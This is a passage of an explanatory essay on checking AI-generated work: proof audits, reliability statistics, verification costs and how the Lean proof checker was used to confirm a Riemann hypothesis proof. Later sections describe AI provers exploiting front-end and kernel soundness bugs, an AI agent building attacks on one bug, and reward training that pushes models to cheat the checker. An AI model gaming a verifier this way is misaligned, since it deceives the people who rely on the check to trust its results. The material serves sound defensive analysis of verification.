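*A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) collects mathematicians' assessments of proofs that OpenAI released. The only assessment of a chapter on a colouring problem found no confirmed error and rated the main theorem very likely correct. This is good evidence about that theorem, although a second assessment would make it stronger. It is weak evidence of how often the same system fails, because companies presumably don't release the attempts they know went wrong, so readers of news about AI mathematics see a selected sample. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) addresses this problem by testing models on randomly sampled conjectures.

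### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

An expert can in principle find the error in a proof by reading it, but can only guess whether a research idea will work until someone tries it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si and colleagues (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some written by experts and some by a language model. Reviewers had already scored the written ideas, and reviewers then scored the finished projects.

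The AI ideas lost far more than the human ones. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the changes in the average scores:

| | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the work was done, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be more effective, rating them 6.00 on average against 4.83 for the human ideas. After it was complete, the AI ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78. The final difference was not statistically significant, so the study shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that the human ideas were better.

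One reason for the drop is that reviewers of the finished projects could see results that reviewers of the proposals often had to guess. Another may be how the AI system chose its ideas. It generated about 4,000 rough ideas per topic and ranked candidates in a tournament. Picking the most attractive of thousands of ideas tends to favor ones that look better than they are, so some drop was likely.

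The models that produced these ideas are now old, and newer ones may well have better ideas. But the difficulty for reviewers remains, because their expertise couldn't replace the experiment when they judged how promising an idea looked.

### Why one good answer doesn't vouch for the next

People often judge an AI system by trying it once or twice. In June, someone who looked first at ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 5 would have seen a new approach that impressed the referees. But the same system's solution to Problem 8 relied on a "fact" that isn't in the literature and that the referees could not easily prove themselves.

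The same unevenness appears on much easier questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people can solve easily. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues point out that models can fail at such tasks even though AI has contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluid flow.

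The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When they had to answer every variant correctly on every try, their scores fell to an average of 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

A simple calculation helps to explain the drop. If a model has an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right, it will get four in a row right with probability

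0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89

If all its errors fell on the same few families of questions, it would be consistently right on about 97% of families. The observed average is closer to what scattered errors would produce. In every family, each of the five best models could produce at least one right answer in four tries. So these models often fail at tasks they can do, and a success shows that a model can do a task but not how often it will.

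Suppose a user can't tell whether a system is right 90% of the time or only 60%. One right answer multiplies the odds that it is right 90% of the time by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Ten right answers in a row would multiply those odds by about 58, provided the answers are independent and the tasks are similar to the ones the user cares about. The user also has to check all ten, since an answer can look right and be wrong.

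Small error rates add up in long documents. If each of 50 statements in a report has an independent 97% chance of being right, the report will be free of errors only about 22% of the time.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The percentages therefore don't carry over to written reports, where the error rate could be higher or lower.

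### Human work fails review too

The studies of proofs don't measure how often human proofs fail, so these failure rates can't be used to compare AI with people. First Proof accepted only problems that its contributors had already solved, so the human score was ten out of ten by design. Castelvecchi's headline, that humans outperform AI on this test, is true in that sense, but the AI systems had one day, while some contributors had taken months.

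A referee read each of these human solutions before the test, and the organisers revised some of them based on the reports. Official answer keys also contain errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test for AI models, and found that 16 of the official answers were wrong or physically impossible. A model that answered one of those 16 questions correctly could have been marked wrong.

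A fair comparison would require mathematicians who hadn't seen the answers to attempt the same unsolved problems within the same 24-hour limit and submit their proofs under animal names to the same referees.

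## When is checking cheaper than producing, and how much is enough?

First Proof recruited 30 expert referees to grade 39 proofs that AI systems had written within a day. Other work takes far less effort to check than to produce. With pencil and paper, most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 = 8,051. A hard Sudoku may take an hour to solve, but to check a finished grid, a reader only has to see that it keeps the printed digits and that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once.

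Computer scientists describe this asymmetry with two classes of yes-or-no problems, such as whether a Sudoku grid of any size has a solution. They call a procedure quick if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. The class P contains the problems that a computer can answer quickly. The class NP contains those for which every "yes" has evidence, such as a completed grid, that a computer can check quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody knows whether every problem in NP is also in P, which is called the P versus NP question. Most researchers expect the answer to be no, which would mean that some problems have solutions that a computer can check quickly but can't find quickly.

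The definition of NP requires only that "yes" answers can be checked quickly. A completed grid shows that a puzzle has a solution, but nobody knows of a kind of evidence that would let a computer quickly confirm, for every unsolvable puzzle, that no solution exists.

### Certificates

Computer scientists call this kind of supporting evidence a *certificate*. Suppose the delivery firm asks an AI agent to plan a round, and the agent reports that one van can visit 40 addresses in under 200 kilometres. The route is the certificate. A short program can confirm that it includes all 40 addresses and add up the distances, so the firm doesn't need to know how the agent found the route, but it does need to trust the program and its table of distances. If the agent had claimed that this was the shortest possible route, the certificate would confirm the route's length but not that every alternative is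 at least as long.

Certificates let people rely on a small program they can examine instead of a large system they can't. TPTP's *Trusting the Verifier* explains that people have more reason to trust a weak checking system, but such a system can confirm only small steps, so the producer has to do more work to spell out the argument in detail. Proof assistants such as Lean check proofs this way.

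The checking program can also have bugs. In *The Ouroboros of ZK*, Firsov and Livshits discuss this problem for zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the private information behind it. They want researchers to prove the checking program correct so that people could safely accept proofs from parties they don't trust.

### Which tasks are easy to check

*Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, published by the AI researcher Jason Wei in July 2025, lists five conditions under which a task is easy to verify. The delivery firm's route meets all of them, while a five-year business strategy meets almost none.

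| Condition | Van route | Five-year strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Shorter is better | Managers disagree about the goal |
| A check takes seconds | A program adds up the distances | The results take years |
| Many solutions can go through the check at once | Thousands of routes | The firm can follow only one strategy |
| The result closely tracks quality | Distances are exact | Luck and competitors also affect profits |
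| Solutions are easy to rank | By kilometres | Only with hindsight, if at all |

Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, because developers can use the check to score a model's answers during training. A fast and accurate check gives the model more to learn from. Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

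As evidence, Wei notes that most benchmarks proposed for AI are easy to verify, and that AI has solved them so far. But he also says that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Benchmarks therefore show rapid progress on tasks that are easy to check, but are weak evidence of how much slower progress is elsewhere. The training mechanism is a better argument for the law. It also explains why the fourth property matters, since flawed tests encourage reward hacking.

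If Wei is right, AI work will tend to be most reliable where readers can easily check it. Someone who comes to trust a model on such tasks will probably trust it too much on tasks that are hard to check.

People can make some tasks easier to check by preparing in advance. Wei gives the examples of an answer key for a mathematics competition and a thorough set of tests for a programming problem. Both take work to prepare, but each new solution then takes almost no effort to check.

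### When checking costs as much as producing

Some checks amount to doing the work again. Wei's examples include checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers and following someone else's data-processing code. Checking can also take longer than producing the work. An AI system can write a report with 200 factual claims in minutes, but a reader who spends five minutes finding and reading the source for each claim will need almost 17 hours to check it.

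A design may look easier to check than it is. A layperson can see whether the pages of a website like Instagram load, but not whether the site protects passwords or will cope with a million visitors. Wei's claim that any layperson can quickly verify whether such a site works properly is therefore too broad. The designer of a payment system can show that one sequence of messages works, but a checker has to consider every sequence that might fail. Ten messages can arrive in 3,628,800 different orders, and attacks add more cases to check.

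Extra effort may not help a reader verify a forecast. If an agent predicts that deliveries will rise by 8% next year, a reader can check its data and arithmetic today, but has to wait until the end of that year to find out whether the prediction was right. If the agent only gave a 70% chance of a rise, even a fall wouldn't show that the forecast was bad. The reader would need to compare many such forecasts with what happened.

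### What a partial check establishes

When a full check takes too long, a reader can check a random sample. Suppose that 4 of the report's 200 claims are false and a reviewer has time for 20. The reviewer will miss all four if they fall among the 180 unchecked claims. The first false claim has a 180 in 200 chance of doing so, the second then has a 179 in 199 chance, and so on:

(180 × 179 × 178 × 177) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 0.65

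So the reviewer finds no error about 65% of the time, even if they make no mistakes in checking. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four errors, they would have to check 105 claims, more than half the report.

A clean sample is still good evidence that the report isn't full of errors. If 28 of the 200 claims were false, 20 random checks would miss them all only about 4% of the time. Twenty checks may therefore be enough for a reader who can tolerate a few mistakes, but they are of little use to one who needs every claim to be right.

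Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how much confidence a reader should have in a whole document after such a check. They call this the *predictive value of pass*. It is the earlier formula for P(right given pass), where "right" now means that the document contains no false claims. Such a document always passes, so s = 1 and

P(right given pass) = b / (b + (1 − b)·f)

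Here b is the estimated chance, before the check, that the document has no errors, and f is the chance that a document with errors passes. In the example above, f is 0.65. If b is 50%, finding no errors in a sample of 20 claims raises the chance that all 200 are right to only about 60%.

A fixed number of checks also provides less evidence as a document gets longer. The table shows the model's results for documents that are equally likely to be entirely correct or to contain exactly two false claims.

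| Claims in the document | Flawed documents that pass 5 checks | Chance that a document is right after passing 5 checks | Checks needed for an 80% chance | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 55% | 64% | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 76% | 57% | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 88% | 53% | 40 | 53 |

When a document has 80 claims, passing five checks is almost no evidence that it is accurate, and 94% of all documents pass. To keep confidence at 80%, a reviewer has to check half the claims, whatever the document's length. An AI system can therefore make a flawed report more likely to pass by adding true statements, whether or not anyone intended this. Limiting a report's length helps its reviewer as much as extra time would.

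Bańka and Chudziak also simulated the checks on documents assembled from claims that people had already labelled as supported or unsupported. The results matched the formula closely, which was almost guaranteed because the simulated reviewer picked claims at random and never misjudged one. The match is therefore not evidence of how well real reviewers do.

The dilution is much weaker when the number of errors grows with length. If a fifth of the claims are false in every flawed document, confidence after five checks falls only from 82% to 76% as documents grow from 10 claims to 80. A few errors in a long, otherwise accurate report are the hardest to find this way.

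Random sampling also doesn't use what a reader knows about where errors are likely, such as the hardest step of a proof. A manager who will act on only three of a report's claims should check those three first.

### Will human checking limit what AI can do?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic theory on the difference between these costs. They argue that as AI makes it cheap to carry out work, people's capacity to verify the work becomes the main limit on economic growth. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge increase. The cost of verifying it is

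w·t / S

where t is how long it takes for the truth about an outcome to emerge, S is the checker's experience, and w is the checker's wage, which rises with experience. A compiler reports some programming errors in milliseconds, while a venture capital investment may take years to succeed or fail.

Experts don't always check work more cheaply. Suppose a reviewer who charges $100 an hour needs six hours for a check, which costs $600. An expert needs only three hours but charges $300 an hour, so the same check costs $900.

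Each task also has a verification budget, the most that anyone is willing to pay to check it. This gives four kinds of work:

| | Checking fits the budget | Checking exceeds the budget |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | "Safe Industrial Zone" | "Runaway Risk Zone" |
| **Hard to automate** | "Human Artisan Zone" | "Pure Tacit Zone" |

Catalini and colleagues worry most about work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check, because firms will be tempted to use it unchecked when other people bear much of the harm. They expect such work to increase because automation removes the junior jobs where future experts learn to recognise errors, and because today's experts produce training data for AI systems whenever they check something.

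One weakness of the argument is that it depends on what counts as verification. Once a check becomes measurable, such as whether a program passes a test, the model classes it as carrying out work instead. Human time then limits verification partly by definition, because the definition excludes checks that machines can do. Catalini and colleagues accept that some work, such as protein folding and mathematical proofs, is much easier to check than to understand. The main questions are how much important work has no such check and whether that share will grow. Answering them with the model would require measurements.

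The formula also combines the effort of checking with the risk of being held responsible for the result. A partner at an investment firm might review a proposal in an afternoon, but the formula treats the review as a large burden because the partner must answer for the result for years. This makes sense for someone who insures the outcome, but someone who only wants to know whether the proposal's figures add up can find out in an afternoon.

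Catalini and colleagues also warn that using AI to check AI gives false confidence when both systems make the same mistakes. The computer scientist Martin Monperrus reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that machines must do the checking, because AI produces work so much faster than people can read it that human reviewers will burn out and eventually approve everything. He is right that people can't read everything, but a fast checker that misses the same errors as the producer will approve wrong work faster. People can also refuse work without a certificate.

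### How much time do people spend checking?

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey calls the time spent checking AI output a "verification tax" in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026). By his account, AI's net saving is the time saved on the draft minus the time spent making sure the draft can be trusted. One of his examples is a trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

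*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

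Frey attributes the slowdown largely to prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. The developers had a lot to correct, since they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. But in Becker and colleagues' analysis of screen recordings, reviewing and cleaning up AI output took only 9% of the time, and waiting took 4%. If a task took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, 9% would be about 11 minutes, so reviewing and cleanup alone don't explain the extra 19. The developers also knew their projects unusually well, which left less for AI to contribute.

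That result is now out of date, and METR's later figures suggest that AI saves time. In February, METR (2026) published results from a second trial, begun in August 2025. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the first trial and 4% less for 47 new ones, although both estimates were compatible with a small slowdown. METR thinks the real savings were probably larger, since some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason.

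Other methods give much larger numbers, but they are less reliable:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| AI estimates of how long tasks done by seven METR staff would have taken without AI, January 2026 | 1.5 to 13 times faster |
| Survey of 349 technical workers, February to April 2026 | Typically 3 times faster, with work worth 1.4 to 2 times as much |
| Informal polls of Anthropic staff, October 2026 | About 12 times as productive |

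METR (2026) treats the range in the first row as a soft upper limit. It says of the survey that people can use AI for tasks that would have taken them a long time but aren't very valuable, such as building an interactive dashboard. The poll figure comes from The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because staff answered with little effort.

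None of these later figures isolates the time people spend checking, which has also become harder to measure because developers often work on something else while an agent runs. The first trial is still useful as a warning about self-reports, because its participants misjudged AI's effect on their own working time by 39 percentage points.

### Who pays for the missing check

People who save time by using AI can create extra work for someone else. Researchers at Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp coined the term *workslop* for AI-generated work that looks good but lacks substance. They surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers in September 2025. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*, 40% had received workslop in the previous month, at a monthly cost of $186 per employee and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000.

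The two amounts are consistent only if the $186 applies to the roughly 40% of employees who receive workslop, since $186 a month for all 10,000 would come to about $22 million a year. The researchers calculated the cost from the time recipients reported spending on each incident, which averaged 1 hour and 51 minutes. But BetterUp says this was only about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work without AI. Counting only those 20 minutes would reduce the $186 to about $34. The rest is largely work shifted from the sender to the recipient, which may be unfair but isn't all waste.

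These are self-reports too, and BetterUp sells services meant to solve the problem. However, in *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026), 53% of respondents also admitted sending colleagues at least some AI-generated work that was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality. Many blamed heavy workloads.

*AI Debt* (2026) extends the point to judges, teachers and peer reviewers, and argues that organisations should measure AI's benefits across a whole process instead of counting only the user's time. In the delivery firm, an employee who saves an hour by sending an unchecked report to six colleagues may create six hours of checking for them. The firm would spend less time overall if the sender checked the report once and attached the evidence.

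### Where to spend the effort

A check is worth doing if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent:

cost of the check < e·(1 − f)·h

Here e is the chance that the work contains a serious error, f is the chance that the check misses it, and h is the harm if nobody finds it, including the cost of putting things right. The estimate of e should come from the system's record on similar tasks. The table uses invented figures to apply the rule to checks that catch 80% of errors (f = 0.2).

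| Work | Chance of error | Harm | Expected harm prevented | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of an internal meeting | 10% | $10 | $0.80 | $5 |
| Script that deletes old customer records, no backup | 2% | $100,000 | $1,600 | $150 |
| The same script, with a backup | 2% | $500 | $8 | $150 |

The summary is the most likely to be wrong, but the harm a check would prevent is too small to justify the effort. Checking the script isn't worthwhile either if there is a backup, but without one it is clearly worth an engineer's time.

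After a check, someone still has to decide whether to use the work. Bańka and Chudziak show that using it makes sense only if its chance of being right is at least L/(V + L), where V is the gain if it is right and L is the loss if it is wrong. The report that passed 20 checks had about a 60% chance of being right, which is enough only if the loss is at most about 1.5 times the gain. If the loss is nine times the gain, the required chance is 90%, and the reviewer would have to check 84 of the 200 claims.

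Making a mistake reversible can be cheaper than looking for it. If a backup costs $20 and reviewing a script costs $150, a firm can make the backup, run the script and skip the review. But a backup can't undo an email that sends customers' addresses to a stranger, so a script that emails customer data needs checking before it runs.

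## What does a proof checker establish?

A proof written for a computer is a certificate that a program can check, like the van route in the previous section. Mathematicians without such a program check their work by rereading it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how one tiny error can invalidate an argument that seemed complete.

In a proof assistant such as Lean, a small program called the *kernel* makes the final decision to accept or reject each proof. Acceptance means that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, its basic assumptions, as long as the kernel and a few other things work properly. It doesn't establish that the formal statement is the one the author had in mind. In 2026 mathematicians used this method to confirm a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but people also found several ways to make Lean accept nonsense.

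### How Lean checks a proof

The theorem below states that the sum of two odd numbers is even. Its definition of "odd" comes from *Lean*, a set of slides by Leonardo de Moura, who created the Lean system.

```lean
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

theorem odd_add_odd (m n : Nat) (hm : odd m) (hn : odd n) :
    ∃ k, m + n = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b + 1, by omega⟩
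```

The symbol ∃ means "there is", and `Nat` is the type of whole numbers from 0 upwards. The first line defines n as odd if there is a k for which n = 2k + 1. The theorem takes two numbers, m and n, and the assumptions `hm` and `hn` that both are odd. It concludes that m + n is twice some whole number.

The proof comes after the first `by`. Its first two lines obtain numbers a and b for which m = 2a + 1 and n = 2b + 1. The last line gives a + b + 1 as the number whose double is m + n, and uses `omega` to prove the arithmetic.

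`obtain` and `omega` are *tactics*, programs that fill in parts of a proof. Lean runs them and expands these three lines into a longer proof in a minimal language, in which every logical step is explicit. The kernel receives only this longer proof. In Lean's logic, a statement is a type, much as `Nat` is, and a proof is an object of that type. The kernel works out the object's type and accepts the proof if that type matches the theorem's statement.

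If the last line gave a + b instead of a + b + 1, `omega` would fail, since 2(a + b) is two less than m + n. If a bug in `omega` produced a faulty argument, the kernel should still reject the expanded proof. The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a professor wrote it or a language model guessed it. A bad prover can waste a lot of computing time, but a false theorem can pass only if there is a fault in the checking.

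### What people still have to trust

The *trusted base* of a proof is everything that must be correct for the verdict to be reliable. It includes the axioms, and an author can add new ones. A file could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line by citing that axiom. The kernel would accept this because the conclusion follows from the assumption.

To rule this out, a reader can type `#print axioms` and the theorem's name. Lean then lists every axiom that the proof uses, including those it uses through other theorems. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three:

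| Axiom | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `propext` | Treating two statements as equal if each implies the other |
| `Classical.choice` | Picking an element from any collection that isn't empty |
| `Quot.sound` | Treating equivalent objects as equal, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4 |

The list also reveals any use of `sorry`, a placeholder that authors put where a proof is still missing.

The rest of the trusted base is harder to inspect. It includes Lean's logic, the kernel's code, the software and hardware that run the kernel, and the definitions in the theorem's statement. Lean files are also programs, and Lean runs parts of them while reading them. Mathematicians use this to create their own notation and tactics, but a malicious file could use it to change what `theorem` does or to tamper with the copy of Lean that is checking it. A tick on the screen is therefore weak evidence if a stranger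 or an AI agent wrote the file.

Some proofs from DeepSeek-Prover, a model trained to write Lean, relied on an earlier bug of this kind in Lean's front end, the part that reads files and reports errors. The bug made incomplete proofs look finished, although the kernel had not failed.

The security company Trail of Bits found another fault outside Lean's kernel while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The fault was in a function that cuts pieces out of text, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying ticks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem.

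Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, reduces what a reader has to trust when checking a proof from an unknown source. The reader supplies a "challenge" file, which contains the theorem statement with `sorry` in place of a proof and imports only libraries the reader trusts. Comparator processes the untrusted file in a sandbox, closed off from the rest of the computer, and exports the expanded proof as data that can't run code. It then confirms that the theorem matches the challenge, checks which axioms the proof uses, and passes the data to one or more kernels.

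### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros are closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

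The proof fills about 17 million lines of code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Alpöge thinks a printed version would be far too long for any human to check. Someone who spent one second on each line, eight hours a day, would need 590 days to look at them all.

Alpöge and Claude had to prove a statement that other people had written. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal version of it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

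Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began publishing results within hours. The log kept by Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, had these entries by the evening of the release:

| Check | Problem it could reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | Missing or broken parts | No errors |
| List the axioms | Hidden assumptions | Only the three standard axioms |
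| Put every file through Lean's kernel again | Steps that had bypassed the kernel | All accepted |
| Run nanoda, a separate kernel written in the language Rust | A bug in Lean's own kernel | Accepted in 27 min 42 s |
| Run con-leche, another separate kernel | A bug in the other kernels | Accepted in 3 min 15 s |
| Compare the theorem with the challenge, using con-leche | A theorem that differs from Mathlib's statement | Matched |

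Another checker, lean4lean, also accepted all the files, although five passed only after Sutherland raised its time limit. Older versions of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, declined to give a verdict because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. This differs from a rejection, which would have meant that the checker had found a fault.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. It applied four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out on 12 November: the statement must be correct, the code must compile, the code must prove that statement, and the proof must be valid. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. The communities also reported that Lean's official kernel had accepted the export. This kernel can't split the work between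 processors, and menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* notes that some full runs in Sutherland's log were still going on 22 November.

The certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's files also prove the generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the Riemann zeta function. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports four checks that covered both results and finished on 21 November without errors. Rubinstein also searched all the source files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption.

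Both Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, which also made the prover. The checks are still external because the verdicts came from programs written by other people, and the files and instructions are public, so anyone who doubts a result can run the same checks without Claude.

On 25 November a shorter proof appeared in the repository *grh-lean*, by lsernau. It has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it too. The reader who needed 590 days for the first version could look through this one in under three days.

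Shortening the proof mainly helps people, since the kernel had already accepted the long one. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the argument with the help of three AI systems. The version of 22 November is 265 pages long, but it still derives a central inequality from thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. The Lean checks had established that the Riemann hypothesis is true before anyone could fully explain why in ordinary mathematical language.

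### The Collatz conjecture, "disproved"

Four months earlier, the same method had failed publicly. The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1.

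De Moura gives the history in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026), which skybrian excerpted at length on the forum Tildes. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, with no `sorry` in it. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, the main outside checker.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, a statement that is never true. Every statement follows from `False`, so anyone who can prove it in Lean can also prove both the Collatz conjecture and its opposite. A fault that allows this is called a *soundness bug*. Gopinathan reported it, and Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day.

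Two unrelated faults had made the disproof possible. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated data type definitions. Nanoda checked that part but left out a different check. Kumar's proof contained an expression that Lean's kernel never inspected and that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had independently reported the nanoda fault, and it was fixed a week before the report to Lean.

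Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested another explanation, that models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs.

Writing an ordinary theorem badly could not have triggered the bug, because Lean's front end would have caught the faulty definition. The author had to use Lean's programming features to send that definition directly to the kernel. However, the exploit worked even with Comparator, according to the 28 July release notes from Lean (2026). Exporting the proof as plain data keeps out malicious code, but it doesn't help if the data itself triggers a bug in the kernel.

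### What AI testing found next

The Collatz bug was one of five soundness bugs that Lean's developers fixed in less than two months. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026, notes of 22 July). Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the last three using the company's internal models (Lean, 2026, notes of 14 September).

| Repair announced | Where the fault was | What still gave the right verdict |
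|---|---|---|
| 22 July | A missing check on part of a definition | Comparator |
| 28 July | A missing check on complicated data types | An up-to-date nanoda |
| 14 September | How the kernel stored the results of comparisons | nanoda |
| 14 September | A case in which the kernel should have stopped but continued | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
| 14 September | A counter used in managing memory | Kernels that don't run on Lean's own runtime software |

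All three September bugs could be triggered only by deliberately constructed input. After the first became known, an OpenAI agent built two attacks that exploited it. The developers fixed the bugs and added further checks, including one on the rules that the kernel generates for data types.

In each row, at least one alternative checker worked correctly, but none worked correctly in every row. Nanoda accepted the false proof in the fourth row. Lean4lean would have missed the Collatz bug, because its code for data types is adapted from Lean's kernel. The table also lists only known bugs. A fault in every checker would be the hardest kind to find, because comparing their results would not reveal it.

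These bugs also affect how strong the checks on the Riemann proof are as evidence. Sutherland compiled the proof with Lean 4.33.1, which already had fixes for two of the OpenAI bugs, according to Lean's release notes. But that version still had the fault that Trail of Bits found, so a successful compilation alone would have been weak evidence. The runs on the exported proof are much stronger evidence because Nanoda doesn't use Lean's runtime software, and Sutherland built con-leche with a later version of Lean.

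### Has trust only moved?

De Moura's postmortem concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works. The Collatz disproof needed a different bug in each of two programs, and it failed once both were up to date. On this view, each attack found leads to a repair, and separately written kernels gradually converge on correct behaviour. Hindustan Times also says that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. That was true of the Collatz bugs, but the OpenAI bug that also fooled nanoda shows that two teams can make similar mistakes.

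A proof checker doesn't remove the need for trust. A reader who doesn't trust the prover has to trust the kernel, and one who doubts the kernel has to trust a second kernel, the program that exports the proof, and the computer. But a kernel is much easier to trust than a long proof. A 17-million-line proof is written once, for one theorem, while thousands of people use the same kernel on different proofs and can report when it fails.

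How much protection a second kernel adds depends on whether wrong proofs come from honest mistakes or deliberate attacks. If a proof with an honest mistake has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing each of two kernels, and the kernels fail independently, it has a 1 in 100 million chance of passing both. This calculation doesn't apply to someone who searches for a proof that both kernels wrongly accept, because they need to find only one combination of faults that works and can then reuse it.

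An AI system may search for bugs in the proof checker even if nobody intended an attack. If developers reward a model whenever Lean accepts its proof, a false proof that exploits a bug earns the same reward as a real one. According to Lean's release notes, some of the kernel bugs survive the export and also affect Comparator unless users add an outside checker such as nanoda. It therefore makes sense to routinely check AI-generated proofs with a second kernel.

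Another approach is to prove that the checker works. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a Lean checker written in Lean and a proof that parts of the kernel are correct. The work had already exposed one soundness bug. Con-leche and con-ron go further, with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. These guarantees assume that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. People also have to trust the computer that runs the checker.

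The kernel could also do less. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* raises this design question in response to the Collatz case, while acknowledging that Isabelle, an older proof assistant, has also had soundness bugs. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated data types, and the Collatz bug was in those rules. Isabelle's most widely used logic constructs its data types from simpler principles outside the kernel, so a mistake in that construction should make a proof fail rather than let a false one through. This approach requires more work outside the kernel.

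Two specialists in formal methods have bet $256 on whether these defences will be enough. One expects that within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof of a supposedly important result will pass Comparator but turn out to be flawed. He expects the flaw to emerge only after at least two experienced Lean programmers have discussed the proof and at least 48 hours have passed. His main reason is that reward training keeps producing models that cheat, and he sees no reason for Lean to be an exception.

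The other, who reviews Lean code for the Mathlib Initiative, also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks that experts would notice in time. They can examine a suspicious proof in many ways, and an attack that fools the kernel usually looks odd under at least one other check. For example, when someone writes the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. This is a good argument about small attacks, but it is less convincing for an attack hidden in millions of lines, which worries him too.

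The bet won't settle the dispute about kernels by itself, because a proof would also count as flawed if its formal statement subtly missed the intended meaning, even if every kernel worked correctly.

### How the risk compares with human refereeing

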